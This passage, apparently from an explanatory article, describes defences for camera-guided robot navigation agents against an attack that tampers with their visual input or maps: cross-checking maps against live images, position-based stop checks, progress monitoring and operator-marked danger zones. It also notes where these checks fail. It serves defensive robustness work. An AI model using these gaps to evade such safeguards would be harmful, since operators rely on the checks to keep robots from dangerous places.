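The robot could also compare the map with its live camera images along the way. If the map shows a white truck at a node, the robot can look for one when it arrives. This check would catch an attacker who had changed only the map. It would also flag some routes that nobody had tampered with, because the truck may have driven away, so a mismatch should make the robot ask for help or replan rather than shut down.

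Agents with reliable coordinates can use simpler checks. A PointGoal system can reject a "stop" command until its position readings show that it is close enough to the goal. It can also detect that its distance to the goal hasn't fallen for 100 commands and switch to a planner that doesn't use the camera. Ying and colleagues' attack left the position readings untouched, so both checks would have had correct data. Neither check works for an agent whose goal is described only as "the chair by the window". For such an agent, the operator can at least mark staircases and other dangerous areas on a map and block any command that would take the robot into them. This requires an estimate of the robot's position that doesn't come from the attacked camera.
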